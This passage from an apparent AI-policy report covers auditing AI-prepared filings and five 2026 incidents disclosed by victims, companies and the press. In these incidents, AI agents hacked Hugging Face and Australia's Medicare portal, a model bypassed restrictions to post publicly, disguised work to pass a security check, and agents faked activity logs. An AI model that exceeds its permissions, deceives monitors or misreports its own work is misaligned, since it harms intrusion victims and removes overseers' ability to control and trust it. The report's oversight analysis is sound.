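*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic into and out of a cluster as raw evidence of its use, but does not cover hidden clusters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes checking fine-tuning by having a customer recompute selected blocks of the work in secure hardware and compare the results with the provider's records. This could help with the series of small improvements, but a regulator could check a round only if it knew the round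 had taken place.

These methods may also have to change as AI development does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and the use of finished models may become harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two. A monitor that recognized only traditional training could miss the fastest-growing part of development.

### Reports prepared by a company's own AI systems

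A company whose AI systems run most of its experiments will probably have them draft its reports too. They could do this quickly and might make fewer copying errors than a tired employee, but they would be reporting on their own work. They could leave out failed experiments, apply a definition inconsistently or, in the worst case, conceal something they had done. An official couldn't detect any of this from the finished report alone.

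Having a second AI system review the report helps less than it seems. *Arya Forge* (2026), a project on financial training data, had two fresh agents built on the same model separately review 200 records. The paper warns that the agents may share mistaken assumptions, so it doesn't treat their agreement as independent evidence. An AI reviewer built on the model that wrote a company's filing would have the same weakness. A different company's model would be somewhat better, but people would still have to examine the original records.

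*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a more useful example. AI agents extracted claims from published sources in two passes, and people resolved the differences to produce a table of 17 claims. The paper calls the process "auditable but not re-executable", meaning that readers can check every entry against the saved sources but can't make the agents repeat their work. That is a reasonable standard for an AI-prepared filing, because officials don't need to reproduce the AI system's work if they can check the filing's figures without the system.

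For that, people would need at least

- an automatic log of every job on every cluster, stored where the AI systems can't edit it;
- a record of who or what started each job, who approved it and when;
- cloud invoices and electricity records from outside the company;
- the source files, instructions, model version and drafts behind the filing, with any corrections people made.

A reviewer could trace a random sample of logged jobs to the filing to find omissions, and trace the filing's figures back to the log to find invented ones. Invoices would help show whether the log itself was complete. If Larkspur claimed that people had examined 3,000 of 60,000 results, the reviewer could check 100 of those 3,000 for comments, changes or time spent reading. If 20 had no sign of human attention, the true share examined would be closer to 4% than to the reported 5%.

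The company has to create these records as the work happens, because nobody can reliably reconstruct thousands of automated decisions a year later. Germer (2026) similarly criticizes the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and independent verification. The prototype *AIBoMGen* (2026) already signs and hashes records during training so that a verifier can detect later changes, but it supports only fairly basic models for tables and images.

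AI-prepared filings also make it harder to punish a company for a false report. ARI's plan, for instance, penalizes knowingly false statements, but a company could say that no employee knew its AI system had written one. The plan's separate penalty for failing to keep records would help. A better rule would also make a named officer certify that people had checked the main figures against the original logs. None of the three state laws specifically requires companies to make that check or to disclose whether AI systems prepared the filing.

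## What came to light in 2026 and through which channel

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) repeatedly acted outside the limits that leading companies had set for them. The public learned of these episodes from a victim, a prime minister, reporters and the companies. As far as the public record shows, none came to light through a filing under a state AI law.

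| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20, after warning signs from May | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Victim, then company post |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 (government); by September 24 (public) | Company email, then the prime minister |
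| Anthropic models and three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 (victims); July 30 (public) | Company review and post |
| OpenAI agents and a German website | May | Unclear | September | Press report |
| OpenAI's paused long-horizon model | Some time before July 20 | During monitored internal use | July 20 | Company post |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. It had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At the time, it knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI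 detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21.

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack, and OpenAI identified itself as the company responsible. OpenAI might have treated the activity as an internal problem if Hugging Face had said nothing, and Hugging Face might still be looking for a human hacker if OpenAI had not come forward.

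The disclosure also revealed an unreleased model that the public might otherwise never have heard of. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but this more capable model carried out most of it. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release" model and later an internal research prototype that it had not intended to release. California requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so OpenAI might never have published one for this model.

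It is hard to say when OpenAI "knew" about the problem. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made some fixes and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

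Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. If a law's reporting deadline runs from "discovery," that period could have started in May, June or July, depending on whose knowledge counts and how much they had to understand.

OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, review the agents' behavior. They reported in August that around 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, according to Mission Local, and the reviewers agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains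 little about what the company knew. California's attorney general didn't subpoena OpenAI until September.

### Cases the victims had missed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company identified all three incidents by July 24, began notifying the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

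The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence was in Anthropic's files for about three months before the company looked for it, and the company then found it within two days. An outside auditor with the same records could have found it much sooner, but probably only by searching all of them. Only about one run in 23,500 contained an incident, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one.

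On June 18, an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model breached the portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records. The Australian government learned of the breach 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

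Documents tabled in Australia's parliament on November 23 give more exact dates. OpenAI had logged the incident internally by August 12, emailed the government on September 10 and got officials' attention a day later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had sent the email to a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach, and Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) had reported it by September 24.

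OpenAI's internal record came 55 days after the breach. OpenAI emailed Australia 29 days later, and the public found out two weeks after that. If California's 15-day deadline had applied from August 12, a report would have been due on August 27, two weeks before the email. That report would have gone to Cal OES, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim.

At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologized and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge.

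### A press report and a paused model

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website. Mission Local describes the incident only briefly, but it is a useful exception because neither the victim nor OpenAI made the connection public.

OpenAI disclosed the last of the five cases voluntarily. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, concerns a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. The public already knew the model existed, because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. The post revealed that the model had bypassed restrictions during internal use and that OpenAI had suspended access to it. OpenAI gave no dates for the incidents or the pause. It had begun restoring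 access "several weeks" before the post, so outsiders learned of the pause only after it was over.

In one of the incidents, OpenAI had asked the model to improve its result on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of the changes training makes to the weights. OpenAI had told it to report only on an internal messaging service, but it got around its restrictions and posted the result on the contest's public page.

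OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The mistaken post let outsiders use a training improvement that an unreleased model had found, but they didn't learn how much of OpenAI's other research such models were doing.

### Whether California's law required any reports

None of the five cases clearly meets California's definition of a critical safety incident. The accounts include no reports of injuries, deaths or billion-dollar damage, so only the category covering deception by a model could apply. That category excludes deception in certain tests and requires increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders also can't confirm that every model involved passed 10^26 operations.

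The Hugging Face attack is the strongest candidate for mandatory reporting. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it uncertain whether any of them was met. The agents had got around their restrictions, but it wasn't public whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply. Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little.

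KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better.

The evidence on deception has changed since July. According to Mission Local, the METR review found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a very clear example of deceiving a monitor. The Cal OES official said on August 10, before the review came out, that the attack "did not meet the threshold." He may have been relying on the catastrophic-risk condition, and the faked logs don't show whether that condition was met. Still, the argument that OpenAI had to report is stronger now than when he spoke.

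The other cases are weaker.

- *Anthropic's tests.* The models reached the internet through a connection that Anthropic had left open by mistake, and the company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.
- *The Medicare portal and the German website.* Published accounts describe access to other people's systems, not deception of OpenAI.
- *The paused model.* It disguised part of its work to get past an automatic security check, which looks like deception against a control. It also told its user openly what it was doing. A contest entry and an attempt to obtain other systems' answers don't obviously bring a catastrophe closer.

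No filing under SB 53 is publicly known for any of the five. The companies could still have filed, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, and a company may report an event that falls short of the definition. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED. The yearly summary due from Cal OES by January 1, 2027 may give the first indication of any filings, although it will be anonymized.

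A filing might not have told officials much anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that state laws require little more than the date and a short description. Among other things, they wanted to know whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before. It had, as early as May, but California's form has no question about earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena recommend that governments require brief reports of any event likely to change their understanding of the risk, with fuller reports later, and give agencies power to investigate. That standard is vague, but it would have covered all five cases, and a short report takes little work.

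OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 is narrower because it concerns breaches of other organizations' confidential data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, at least the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, and probably the Medicare breach, if unpublished statistics count as confidential. It would not cover the paused model's public post.

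### What companies published about AI-led research

Two companies also published figures on AI-led research in September. Both were describing planned work, and neither had to explain an accident.

Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development includes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads," which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

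If those models wrongly labeled a tenth of the human-led work as led by Claude, a true share of 18% would be measured as 26%, because a tenth of the other 82% is about 8%. But the same error in February would have produced a figure of at least 10%, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. A constant error therefore can't explain the rise. The reported increase is more believable than the reported share itself, provided that Anthropic didn't change its raters or method in between.

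OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern." Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and still set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

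Anthropic estimated a share of its work, while OpenAI announced that its system could do a certain kind of task. An official who read both publications couldn't tell which company had handed over more of its research to AI. Neither publication gives the share of computing that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to report, so an auditor couldn't check either claim against cluster logs as they could that share.

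No US law required either company to publish these figures. The closest requirement is that large developers send Cal OES a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments. A company can mention AI-led research there but doesn't have to give a percentage. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the federal proposals that would make such disclosures mandatory had not been enacted.

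SB 53 also probably would not punish a company for getting the figures wrong. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a figure for the share of research that AI systems lead does not clearly count as one.

California may go further. On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations by outside experts, which are not yet law. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they propose wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and state power to order a dangerous model shut down. They also propose a power to cap recursive self-improvement and measures to make it more transparent. Testing during training would involve outsiders well before a model's release. A cap would require a reliable measure of how much AI systems contribute to AI development, and a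 company that rated its own systems would have a reason to understate their contribution.

### From the known cases to hidden ones

The five cases can't show how many similar ones never became public. Five known cases would suggest about ten in all if each had a 50% chance of coming out, or about a hundred if the chance was 5%.

There is a little evidence on how likely victims are to notice an intrusion themselves. Four of the affected organizations are known either to have noticed the intrusion or to have learned of it from the AI company. Only Hugging Face had noticed; the Australian government and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not. Four cases are far too few for an estimate, and the sample leaves out episodes that nobody noticed and intrusions that a victim noticed but couldn't trace to an AI company.

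The disclosure of three of the five cases traces back to a single attack on Hugging Face, which was watching its systems closely. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the attack, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement. If the agents had attacked a less careful company, the public might know much less about all three cases.

KQED warned in July that the lack of similar disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI didn't mean that nothing had happened at those companies. Meta disclosed an incident within days, according to The Next Web.

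These cases are weaker evidence about hidden training. Four of the five involved another organization's computers, and in the fifth the model posted on a public website. An unreported training run could stay within the developer's own data center or the machines it rents, leaving no victim to report it. The same is true of a series of small improvements, or of AI systems running experiments on an internal cluster. The 2026 cases did reveal unreleased models, but only because the models misbehaved, and all of them belonged to companies already known to be training frontier models. The cases are not evidence that any company is hiding a training program, and they don't show how anyone would find one.

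Anthropic reported incidents that the victims had missed, which is evidence that a company will sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts. But it did so nine days after a rival had admitted something worse, and it took care to explain how its own incidents differed. A company also has much less to lose by disclosing an accident that is already over than by revealing a secret project that gives it an advantage over its competitors.
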